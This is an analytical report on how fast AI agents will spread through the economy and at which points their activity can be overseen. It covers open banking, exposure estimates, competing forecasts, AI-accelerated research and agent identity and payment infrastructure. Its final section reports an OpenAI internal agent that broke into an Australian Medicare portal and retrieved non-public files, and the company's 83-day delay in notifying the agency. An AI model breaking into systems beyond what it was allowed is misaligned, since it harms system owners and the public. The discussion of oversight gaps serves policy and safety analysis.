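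In August 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority, the British competition regulator, decided that the nine largest providers of current accounts must provide access to them through a common API, at their own expense. With a customer's consent, an authorized company could then read the account and start payments from it. The system opened in January 2018, though five of the nine banks needed extra time. It had about 1 million users by January 2020, 10 million by July 2024 and 15 million by the middle of 2025.

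Reaching 10 million users took nearly eight years from the decision, even though the industry's records were already digital. A legal right wasn't enough by itself. The banks had to fund a separate body to write the technical standards, and another regulator had to authorize the companies that wanted access. Until 2022, customers also had to confirm their identity with their bank every 90 days or the app lost its connection.

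The results are useful but narrower than the regulator hoped. Small firms can feed bank transactions into their accounting software, lenders can check an applicant's income without paper statements, and people can pay tax bills directly from their accounts. The regulator had mainly wanted more competition between banks, but the largest banks still hold most current accounts.

Open banking is an unusually good precedent for agents because it lets outsiders act as well as read. Many access rights only cover copying data. SAP's policy, for example, exempts data exports required by law, but a manufacturer's right to export its invoices doesn't let an agent approve one. Ropes & Gray sees growing interest in laws on AI agents' access to websites. If Britain's experience is a guide, even a law that passed quickly would need years of work on standards and licensing before many people benefited.

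### How much does permission limit agents?

Nobody has counted the agents that owners turn away. The importance of permission probably depends on whose system the agent needs.

A firm's managers can let agents into its own systems, and any disputes are internal. When the firm rents software, the supplier's conditions mostly add to the cost of using agents. SAP's customers, for example, can use outside agents if they connect through the routes it allows and, perhaps, accept its prices. Permission doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for this kind of work, since the builders Pan and colleagues surveyed worried more about reliability than compliance. However, the survey leaves out any project that a supplier stopped at the outset.

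Permission can be the most important limit on what an agent can do on another company's website. Muse shopped on Amazon one weekend but was blocked by the end of it, and no reported change in the model or the website explains the block. Better models won't help agents buy and book things much if a site's owner is determined to refuse them and can recognize them.

This gives machine interfaces an advantage that success rates and running costs don't capture. An agent that uses a shopper's screen can start without asking the system's owner, and after the August decision its maker may face less risk under hacking law, but the owner can still block it overnight. An API key takes longer to get, but it usually comes with the owner's consent and a contract, so a business that depends on an agent every day has good reason to wait for a key.

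## What does this imply for forecasts of agent deployment?

A forecast of agent deployment needs estimates of both how much work AI could do and how quickly organizations will hand that work to it. Economists have published many estimates of the first but few of the second.

### How much work can software reach?

The best-known estimate, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), dates from when most people knew language models only as chatbots. It rated 19,265 tasks from the O\*NET catalog of occupations, counting a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes a person, with no loss of quality. A task was directly exposed if a chatbot alone could do this. Other tasks were exposed only if someone first built software around the model, for example to fetch a company's records.

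Human raters judged 15% of tasks directly exposed. Including tasks that needed added software raised the share to 47%, or 56% when GPT-4 did the rating. The difference was larger for whole jobs. In the later *GPTs are GPTs* article in *Science*, 1.8% of jobs had more than half their tasks exposed to a model with a simple interface, compared with 46% after counting current and likely future software. So even in 2023, most of the estimated exposure depended on software built around the model.

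The individual ratings are much less reliable than the totals. GPT-4 also put about 15% of tasks in the directly exposed group, but its choices correlated at only 0.22 with the human raters', which implies that they agreed on roughly a third of the tasks in the group. The human raters mostly judged general activities without knowing which occupation was involved. One such activity, carrying out financial transactions, covers both a casino cashier handing over money and an online merchant emailing a receipt.

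Later estimates vary just as widely. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a study for the International Labour Organization, found that one in four workers worldwide had a job with some exposure to generative AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) comes closer to measuring what agents can reach. It used seven openly available models to rate 18,796 O\*NET tasks for a system that can browse the web and use office programs through a worker's own login. The system had no custom connection to the employer's software, so it was roughly an agent working at level 2.

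Mouchel and colleagues then counted the American workers in occupations with an exposure score above one half. The count depends on how heavily the score weights tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software or the ability to interpret images.

| Credit for such tasks | Workers, 2023 ratings | Workers, 2026 ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
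| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

Giving full credit instead of none multiplies the count by 13 in the 2023 ratings, but by only 3.5 in the 2026 ratings. One likely reason is that current systems can do some things that used to need added software, such as operating a spreadsheet. But the models that did the rating, their instructions and the definitions all changed too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of progress in AI. The instructions alone make a big difference. When the same seven models rated the tasks without access to news articles, research abstracts and details of working conditions, the count at half credit was 69.0 million.

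Mouchel and colleagues say no data can settle how much credit unbuilt software deserves. That is true of an index of what AI can do today, but forecasters can base the credit on an estimate of what the software would cost to build. If an agent can write a connector for $50, a five-year forecast should give nearly full credit to a task that lacks only a connector, and less to one that also needs a bank's permission.

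Remote work provides a rough check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. If people can do a job entirely from home, almost everything they need must reach them through a screen or a telephone. In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used surveys of working conditions to rule out jobs that require, for example, daily work outdoors, and estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. Those jobs paid 46% of wages. In practice, people have worked from home on only about a quarter of paid workdays in recent years, according to a monthly survey by the economists Barrero, Bloom and Davis.

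The 48.7 million workers in the table are also about 37% of the total, but this is partly a coincidence because the two methods measure different things. Counting remote jobs leaves out digital work in other jobs, such as a nurse's notes, and includes work that agents may do badly, such as calming an angry client on a video call. Still, a reasonable guess is that software can currently reach about 40% of work.

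Agents and chatbots do far less than they could. Of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match to Anthropic's usage data, only 7.6% had enough recorded use to count. Forecasters disagree mainly about how quickly the gap between possible and actual use will close.

### Three forecasts and what would refute them

#### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the economy profoundly but slowly. In their account, researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and finally organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on the later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century,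 although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that "deployment is not diffusion". They use "deployment" to mean making a capability available, which a company can do overnight for hundreds of millions of people. Diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite an estimate that Americans used generative AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, even though many had adopted it. He expects the large effects to take decades.

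One of their examples also supports a faster forecast. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the reasoning model automatically. A change in the product removed the barrier almost at once, and no institution had to adapt.

It is difficult to say what would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they describe its core as "almost tautological" and decline to offer scenarios for 2035 or 2045. They did say they expected 2027 to look much like 2025. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, although they doubt that this would overcome obstacles outside the technology. It would also count against their view if heavily regulated organizations such as hospitals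 and banks gave whole processes to agents within a year or two of the models becoming capable, because institutions would then be slowing adoption much less than they think.

Economic data up to the spring of 2026 mostly supported them. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, cited the journalist Derek Thompson's summary that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

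Later data are harder to reconcile with forecasts that AI's effects will take "decades". *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks the labor market. By August, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI showed a gap of 7% for all workers and 20% for the youngest. Job postings in these occupations were 29% below those in the least exposed. If AI caused most of this, its effects are arriving sooner than those forecasts suggest. But employers may also have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do later, and companies that had adopted AI were adding staff faster than others.

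#### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made nearly the opposite forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI companies to build a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a firm much as a new employee does. The agent would get a login, read the firm's documents, ask colleagues questions and use the same programs. The firm wouldn't have to redesign its systems, because it already has a process for onboarding people.

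Aschenbrenner's agent reduces both of the preparation costs defined earlier, building software (*b*) and everything else (*h*). It needs few connectors because it can use the screen, and it picks up unwritten rules by working with people who know them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the argument's implication that if agents can solve their own deployment problems, the slow spread of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to how fast agents will spread.

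Aschenbrenner also thought deployment might rise suddenly. Integrating weaker models into a firm takes so much tedious work that drop-in workers could arrive before most firms had finished. Firms that had waited would then adopt the drop-in workers directly. This is consistent with the adoption threshold, since a firm that expects preparation costs to fall has good reason to wait.

The forecast would look doubtful if agents became reliable at long office tasks but each new customer still needed months of custom engineering. It would gain support if firms began to give agents ordinary logins and got useful work from them within days, without outside help.

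So far, Aschenbrenner has been more accurate about agents' ability to use a computer than about their ability to work like an employee. Agents can now do most short office tasks through a screen, but they complete fewer than half of long tasks without a mistake. AI companies have also had to help customers use agents. In 2025, for example, OpenAI was sending its own engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with individual farmers, which wouldn't be necessary if agents could learn a new workplace on their own, as a capable employee can. It is too early to settle the forecast, though, because Aschenbrenner gave 2027 as the date for models that could do an AI researcher's job.

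A drop-in worker may also be blocked from websites that a human employee can use. A firm can give an agent an employee's login, but another company may still refuse the agent access to its website, as Amazon refused Muse.

#### Grounded scaling

In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) of the Chinese technology company Alibaba expect agents to work much better once the systems around them give reliable answers that an agent can check. They point out that many systems shuffle search results, show different prices to different visitors or list goods that have sold out. A human shopper can cope with this, but an agent carries each error into the next step.

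Errors compound as they do for screen agents, but Ding and Wang attribute them to the system, not the agent. If each step independently gives a correct result with probability *δ*, an agent that doesn't retry completes *k* steps with probability *δ*<sup>*k*</sup>. Buying from a new supplier might take six steps: finding suppliers, comparing them, asking about options, negotiating, paying and confirming delivery. The agent would complete all six 53% of the time if *δ* is 0.9, but only 26% of the time if *δ* is 0.8.

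Ding and Wang rank systems from D0 to D4. A D0 system is for people only, like many systems at level 2. D1 to D4 systems have a machine interface, which puts them at level 3, but they differ in how far an agent can rely on them. They place the main business APIs at D2, with documented formats and predictable response times but no independent way to check an answer. At D3, the owner also provides stable results and a separate service that can confirm, for instance, that an item is in stock or a payment has cleared. Ding and Wang expect success to rise sharply at D3, because agents can learn from verified results and do better on later tasks.

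The formula by itself predicts a large but smooth rise in success. Increasing *δ* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles success on a six-step task. The sharp rise would have to come from the learning process, which Ding and Wang haven't measured. They outline a test that would corrupt a set share of the tool results in τ-bench, the simulated shop, but they don't report running it.

Retries are a bigger problem for the argument. Ding and Wang promise to retract it if agents in real use complete more than 90% of workflows with at least eight steps on D2 systems. They say their theory predicts less than 50% when *δ* is 0.9, even with generous retries. Their own formula for retries contradicts this. With two independent attempts at each step, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and

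0.99<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.92

So a single retry per step would be enough to pass their threshold. But the agent has to notice that the first attempt failed, and retrying doesn't help if the stock list is wrong both times. This is a stronger argument for good checks than for systems that always behave the same way.

Nobody seems to have reported a sharp rise in agents' success after a platform added such checks. The evidence that checking matters is less direct, such as the large share of agent activity in software, where tests are quick. Agents have come fairly close to the retraction threshold on short office tasks, which can take about 30 actions, but this was on researchers' test machines, not in businesses. Alibaba runs large trading platforms, the kind of system that Ding and Wang consider most valuable for AI.

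### An illustrative forecast

A small model can show how much these disagreements matter. Suppose *s* is the share of all work at a given level of digitization. Each year, agents take over a fraction *a* of the work at that level that people still do. After *t* years, agents do this share of all work:

*D*(*t*) = sum over the four levels of *s* × [1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*t*</sup>]

An agent counts as doing a task if it carries out most of the steps, even if a person approves the result. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that agents start from zero and that no work changes level.

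| Level | Share of all work | Taken over each year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 35% | 1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 25% | 3% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 3.0% | 8.1% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 2.5% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| All work | 100% | | 6.6% | 17.1% | 25.2% |

The last three columns give shares of all work. For example, agents take over 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of level 2 work in three years. Since level 2 is 30% of all work, that comes to 8.1%. The shares don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

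These inputs are guesses. Levels 2 and 3 together make up 40%, in line with the estimates of reachable work, but nobody has measured how work divides among the four levels. At 25% a year, agents do half of the level 3 work after about two and a half years. Coding assistants spread over a similar period, becoming widespread among programmers within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At 10% a year, reaching half takes six and a half years. The report says AI for medical diagnosis often takes three to five more years to reach widespread use after it matches doctors in research settings.

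Suppose screen-based agents become as good as those that use an API, so that level 2 work also moves to agents at 25% a year. The next table compares this change with changes to the other assumptions.

| Assumptions | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 7% | 17% | 25% |
| Screen agents as good as API agents | 11% | 26% | 36% |
| Half of level 0 and level 1 work moves to level 2 at the start | 9% | 24% | 35% |
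| All adoption rates doubled | 13% | 30% | 40% |
| All adoption rates halved | 3% | 9% | 14% |
| Screen agents as good as API agents, all rates halved | 6% | 15% | 22% |

Better screen agents add about 11 percentage points to deployment after five years, roughly as much as immediately digitizing half of all the work that isn't on a screen. Adoption rates matter even more. Halving them results in 14% deployment after five years, while doubling them results in 40%. With slow adoption, even excellent screen agents leave deployment below its level in the starting case.

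This comparison isn't proof, because any assumption can look important if you change it a lot. But there are two reasons to think it is fair. First, coding assistants and medical AI show that adoption times can differ by more than a factor of two. Second, the screen scenario is generous, because it assumes the interface is the only reason level 2 work moves to agents more slowly. If permission and checking account for half of the difference between the two rates, the level 2 rate rises only to 17.5%, and the five-year result is 31% instead of 36%.

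So the most important assumption is how quickly organizations hand over work that agents can already reach. In the starting case, people still do half of the level 2 and level 3 work after five years, even though agents already have an interface for all of it.

The gating claims put upper limits on the forecast. If agents needed level 3, they could do at most 10% of the work in this example unless firms built more machine interfaces. If they needed only level 2, as the moderate claim holds, the limit would be 40%. These limits matter a great deal over twenty years. Over five years, however, the moderate claim lowers the forecast only from 25% to 20%, because agents get little done at levels 0 and 1 anyway. Being wrong about the moderate claim therefore has little effect on a forecast for the next few years.

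The model probably overstates how many complete jobs agents could do. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) warns that averaging over tasks can mislead when tasks form a chain or when one of them is a bottleneck. Suppose a process has five tasks, each with an independent 80% chance of being at level 2 or above. The whole process is on a screen only

0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 33%

of the time. In the other two-thirds of cases, a person has to do at least one task, and the agent may have to wait for them. On average, 80% of the tasks are within the agent's reach, but it can finish only a third of the processes by itself.

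The model may understate deployment in other ways. Its fixed yearly rate doesn't account for better AI models, and it doesn't let agents digitize work as they go. If agents gradually raised the level 2 rate from 10% to 25% over five years, the result would fall between the starting case and the screen scenario. Aschenbrenner's jump would look different, with several slow years followed by one in which most of the waiting firms adopted agents. Five years of smooth growth wouldn't rule out such a jump.

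### AI research is already digital

AI research has almost none of the obstacles that slow agents elsewhere. Researchers keep their code, data and results on computers, and an agent can start an experiment with a typed command. Test scores often show within hours or days whether a change has helped. An AI company owns its systems, so no outsider can refuse access, and it employs people who can build any missing interface. Aschenbrenner similarly argued in 2024 that AI companies could automate their own research without first solving robotics or automating the rest of the economy.

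Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Research didn't necessarily speed up by the same factor, because agents can write long programs that add little, and engineers now spend much of their time directing and reviewing.

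The share of research that Claude leads is a more useful measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the company has an interest in showing that its product can do valuable work. Even so, a rise that large in six months would be hard to explain by generous ratings alone, unless the ratings became much more generous over that time.

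The 26% figure also gives a sense of how much people still limit the pace. Suppose agents did that share of the work at no cost in researchers' time, while the rest went no faster than before. The same researchers could then complete

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as much work. A bigger speedup requires Claude to help with the work that people lead as well, which it evidently does, since it writes most of the code.

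METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speedup. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. The estimate also covers only tasks with clear instructions, whereas much ordinary work begins with a vague request.

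This evidence counts against one part of the normal-technology argument. According to *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay holds that each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous one is widely deployed. At Anthropic, progress seems to have sped up while most businesses still weren't using AI. The company learned from programmers who used its models, but it didn't have to wait for hospitals or insurers to adopt them.

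AI research also depends on data centers, chips and electricity, so an agent may have to wait for computers to test its ideas on. Agents could speed up some of the work of providing these, such as chip design, but they can't physically construct data centers. Progress might therefore slow again once the easy gains from faster programming are used up. METR's estimate doesn't show how long the faster pace will last.

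For now, the lack of digitized environments seems to slow the deployment of agents in the wider economy much more than it slows the development of better models. A forecaster who sees few agents in hospitals or warehouses therefore can't conclude that AI progress is slow. The delay may even make the eventual change more abrupt. For example, if a hospital needs four years to approve agents and prepare its systems, and models keep improving at twice their old pace, the first agent it deploys will be ahead of today's by what used to be eight years of progress.

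## At which points could oversight of agents act?

An AI agent can act only through software that somebody runs, which gives other people places to watch and stop it. A chokepoint is a point through which most agent activity must pass and where someone can observe, limit or stop it. Whether a point is a chokepoint depends on who runs it and how easily agents can go around it.

### One order, from request to warehouse

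Suppose an office manager asks an agent to check the budget and order ten desk lamps for no more than $400.

The model provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, runs the model on its own computers, so it receives the manager's request and the result of every step. It can stop the run, close the account or train the model to refuse. But its contracts may limit what it keeps or inspects, and it may never learn whether the lamps arrived. If the office downloads an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can copy) and runs it on its own computer, the model's developer can't see or stop the run.

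The agent product is the software that runs the loop. Its developer can see the whole job if the software reports back, and decides which tools the model gets and when a person has to approve a step. This makes the product a natural place for what Chan and colleagues call an oversight layer. The layer combines a monitor that detects when someone should step in with a way for that person to do so. They doubt that the market will supply enough oversight layers. A company that earns money when agents buy things or view ads has little reason to help users limit those activities.

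To read the budget, the agent needs a credential, a digital proof that it may enter the system. The office's IT department issues the credential, usually through an identity service from a company such as Microsoft. The department can see which account entered which system and when, but not what the manager asked for. Cancelling the credential shuts the agent out of every system that relies on it.

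The connector to the accounting system logs each call the agent makes, such as "read budget, office supplies". Whoever runs the connector can remove a tool or restrict it to certain records, but can't see what the agent does elsewhere.

Once the agent leaves the office's systems, its requests to many websites first pass through a network service such as Cloudflare. The service can block or slow these requests but has little information about their purpose. When the agent pays, the bank and the card network can see the shop, the amount and the time, but usually not the goods. They can decline the payment and sometimes reverse it.

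The last point is the shop, which can reject the order or cancel it before the lamps ship. The shop knows whether the lamps have left the warehouse, though it may not know that an agent placed the order.

### Testing the points

A point is more useful for oversight if a lot of activity passes through it, few parties run it, and it shows what the agent is trying to do rather than only a single action. It should also be hard to avoid, and its operator should answer to someone for how it uses its power.

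The share of harmful activity that passes a point matters more than the share of all activity. Suppose 90% of agent activity uses models that providers host, and the providers catch 95% of harmful requests. If harmful requests are spread evenly, the providers catch

0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

of them. If half of the harmful requests go to models that people run themselves, the figure falls to

0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 48%

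even though ordinary users have changed nothing.

The entries in this table are rough judgments, since nobody has measured most of them.

| Point | Activity that passes it | Parties that run it | What it shows | Cost of avoiding it | To whom the operator answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Most ordinary use, but not models people run themselves | A few large companies | The goal and the steps | Low for anyone who can run an open model | Customers, investors and some regulators |
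| Agent product | Only its own users' | Thousands, since anyone can write a loop | The goal and the steps | Very low | Mostly customers |
| Identity and credentials | Much use inside firms, little on the open web | A few large vendors, but each employer sets the rules | Who entered which system | Low if users share passwords | The employer |
| Connector | Calls to one system | Thousands | Single actions | Low if the agent can use the screen | The system's owner |
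| Payment service | Only actions that move money | A few card networks and many banks | The payee and amount | High for ordinary shopping | Financial regulators and courts |
| Network service | Much web traffic | A few large companies | Single requests | Moderate | The websites that pay for it |
| System that carries out the action | Everything done on that system | Millions | Single actions | High, as the agent has to break in or go elsewhere | Its users and the courts |

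No point of oversight meets every criterion. Model providers are few and can see what an agent is for, but a determined person can run an agent without them. Payment services are hard to avoid and already answer to regulators, but most agent actions don't involve a payment. The system that carries out an action is the only point that can't be bypassed. There are far too many such systems for a regulator to supervise one by one, so rules for their owners have to be simple and general.

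The provider knows the goal and the shop knows the outcome, but they can't easily match their records. A shop that receives a suspicious order can't tell which provider to ask.

### Agent infrastructure

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose filling such gaps with agent infrastructure, meaning systems and shared protocols outside the agents. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which change a driver's surroundings, whereas driver training changes the driver. Agent infrastructure has three functions.

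Attribution connects actions to an agent and to whoever is responsible for it. Suppose a small hotel receives 200 fake bookings overnight from 50 visitors that seem unrelated. One agent may have divided the job among 50 sub-agents. An agent ID, a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, could link the sub-agents to the agent that created them. Identity binding could then link that agent to a person or company. The hotel wouldn't have to learn the name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it in a legal dispute, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

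An ID could also carry certificates, such as one confirming that a person regularly reviews the agent's work. A certificate is only as reliable as the check behind it. For example, TRUSTe often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

The second function is interaction, or shaping how agents deal with others. For example, a malicious message might spread from agent to agent through an airline's booking service. If agents use a separate entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel, the airline can close it while people keep booking on the website. Without a separate entrance, the airline has to guess which visitors are agents or close the whole site.

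Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that building separate channels for agents might be urgent. Agents still struggled with pages made for people, so developers would have welcomed an easier alternative. The best agents have since overtaken people on short screen tasks, which has removed much of that incentive. Separate channels now have to attract developers with lower costs and higher request limits.

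The third function, response, is detecting and repairing harm. If the office's agent orders 100 lamps instead of ten, a rollback could cancel the order and return the money. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and American law lets consumers dispute them. But somebody still has to pay for the wasted work, and developers have less reason to prevent mistakes if undoing them is free. Chan and colleagues suggest making users pay an insurance premium or part of each loss. Some harms, such as an injury or the disclosure of a confidential file, can't be rolled back.

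The shop could also report the unusual order. These incident reports matter most for agents that run on a user's own computer, because no company in between is watching them.

Most of this infrastructure becomes more useful as more parties adopt the same version, which favors large companies and makes early mistakes hard to reverse. The internet's routing system, for example, lets any network claim it can carry traffic to any other. In 2008 a Pakistani provider made a false claim of this kind to block YouTube at home and accidentally took the site down worldwide, yet networks have been slow to adopt a version that verifies such claims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, that companies may not agree on common standards for agents or may ignore them.

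### What exists in 2026

#### Identity

Identity schemes are most developed for agents that a firm runs itself. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own identity, separate from any employee's account. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), every agent must have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for its purpose and for decisions such as when to retire it. The system records actions under the agent's identity, and an administrator can disable it to remove the agent's access to the organization's resources. In the lamp example, the log would list the purchasing agent as having read the budget, whereas under a shared login it would list the manager.

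Shared logins are still common. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people sharing their own passwords with agents, or giving them API keys that stay valid for a long time. Anyone who holds such a key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in files.

Better tools already exist. OAuth 2.0, an established standard, lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password. An extension called DPoP ties an access token to a secret held only by its rightful holder, so a thief who steals only the token can't use it. Newer specifications are meant to narrow permissions each time one agent passes work to another. But the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that the systems for managing such detailed permissions are still maturing.

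#### Signed web requests

On the open web, an agent can identify itself by signing its requests. Its operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Software signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the public key to confirm who sent it and that nobody altered the signed parts. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing requests in 2024 and began adapting it for bots and agents in 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests.

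A signature can prove which company operates an agent, but not what the agent's user wants. It also helps only when developers choose to have their agents sign. A shop can admit the signed agents it trusts, but an unsigned request may come from a person or from an agent whose developer prefers not to identify it. If shops mainly use signatures to turn agents away, developers will have good reason to stop signing.

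#### Payments

Axios reports that Stripe, Mastercard and OpenAI are adding payment systems for agents that shop. Such systems typically give the agent narrower permission than a card number would. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. The office manager could sign one that allows up to $400 for desk lamps, and the payment company could later check the purchase against it. OpenAI and Stripe's scheme uses a payment token that works only at one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

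If someone tricks the agent, a token limited to $400 at one shop caps the loss at $400, but the agent can still buy the wrong lamps. Payment mandates cover only a purchase and its payment, as *Law at the Speed of AI* points out, so they don't control what the agent does with the office's budget data. When agents sell services to each other, somebody also has to verify that the seller delivered. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists this verification among the requirements for a trustworthy system.

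Existing payment law can hinder agents that make purchases for people. European rules generally require people who pay online to prove their identity in two ways and to approve a specific amount and payee. This protects well against an agent that spends money without permission, but an agent would struggle to buy a plane ticket when the price drops at 3 a.m., because the user may be asleep.

#### Official standards

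NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents on February 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). That month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how businesses can apply existing identity standards to agents. One of its questions is how to set minimal permissions for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

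The project starts with agents inside businesses, where owners have the most control. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, although these are the agents public websites most need to recognize. NIST's guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that it often influences what supervisors expect and what buyers require.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and Chan and colleagues suggest that agent IDs could help with this. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the Act also requires logs and human oversight. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are turning these requirements into detailed standards, which the European Commission requested in 2023, when few businesses used agents. A company could follow a good standard for logging its own AI system and still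 be unable to trace an order through the software of five other companies.

### Objections

#### The agent can look like its user

An agent that works in a person's logged-in session may be indistinguishable from that person, and puzzles meant to keep out bots are unreliable. NIST considers consumer agents the hardest case, because a shop has little or no control over how these agents identify themselves. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways to log in without passwords, is in the early stages of work on credentials that would tie an agent to its user.

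A system's owner can often avoid having to recognize agents by checking the action instead of the visitor. For example, a bank can ask for a fingerprint before the first payment to any new recipient, whoever seems to be asking. This works as long as the agent can't supply the fingerprint itself.

People who get too many such requests learn to click "allow" without reading. Suppose a firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing all of them would take 83 hours a day. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, reviewing only those would take 40 minutes.

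*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that people may be unable to keep up with groups of agents that act at superhuman speed, and that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail. It adds that close oversight removes much of the benefit of using an agent. These are good reasons to limit in advance what an agent can do, for example with a spending cap, and to rely less on someone noticing a mistake in time.

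#### Attackers don't ask for permission

Criminals won't register their agents or sign their requests. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attacks have become faster and less expensive because attackers can combine widely available attack software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Model providers can look for the resellers and close their accounts, but they can't withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded.

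So identity schemes and access rules are poor defenses against attackers. They can help somewhat if most honest agents identify themselves, because defenders then have fewer unknown visitors to examine. Most of the protection has to come from the target systems. The agency found that the attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, which suggests ordinary security work, such as installing updates promptly, would still stop many of these attacks.

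#### Owners can use safety as an excuse

SAP and Amazon, which offer AI agents or assistants of their own, cited security when they restricted other companies' agents. Official support for access controls could make such restrictions easier to justify. Axios expects competition in software to shift toward control of the APIs, data and permissions that agents need, which would make companies more tempted to restrict competitors' agents.

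Regulators can keep security controls and still make it harder for owners to use them as an excuse to refuse other companies' agents. They can require an owner to publish its conditions, apply them to its own agents, give a reason when it refuses an agent, and allow an appeal to somebody outside the company. In Britain, a regulator, not the banks, decides which companies may use open banking. These rules wouldn't settle every case, because a security rule can apply equally to everyone and still favor the company that wrote it, for example by requiring a certificate that only that company's agents already have.

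### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The prime minister said that nobody believed, at that stage, that the agent had obtained personal information, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026).

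Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government released to parliament. OpenAI's internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body, then turned to the Medicare portal.

Most of the oversight points in the lamp example played no part here, because OpenAI was the model provider, the agent's developer and its user, and the agent entered without an account. Only OpenAI and the government were well placed to notice, and both were slow.

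| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
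| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national security officials learn of the breach | 92 |

Better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, but for the next 29, OpenAI already knew about the incident and hadn't told the portal's owner. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the authorities. A similar duty to notify the owner would have brought the warning by August 15, almost four weeks earlier.

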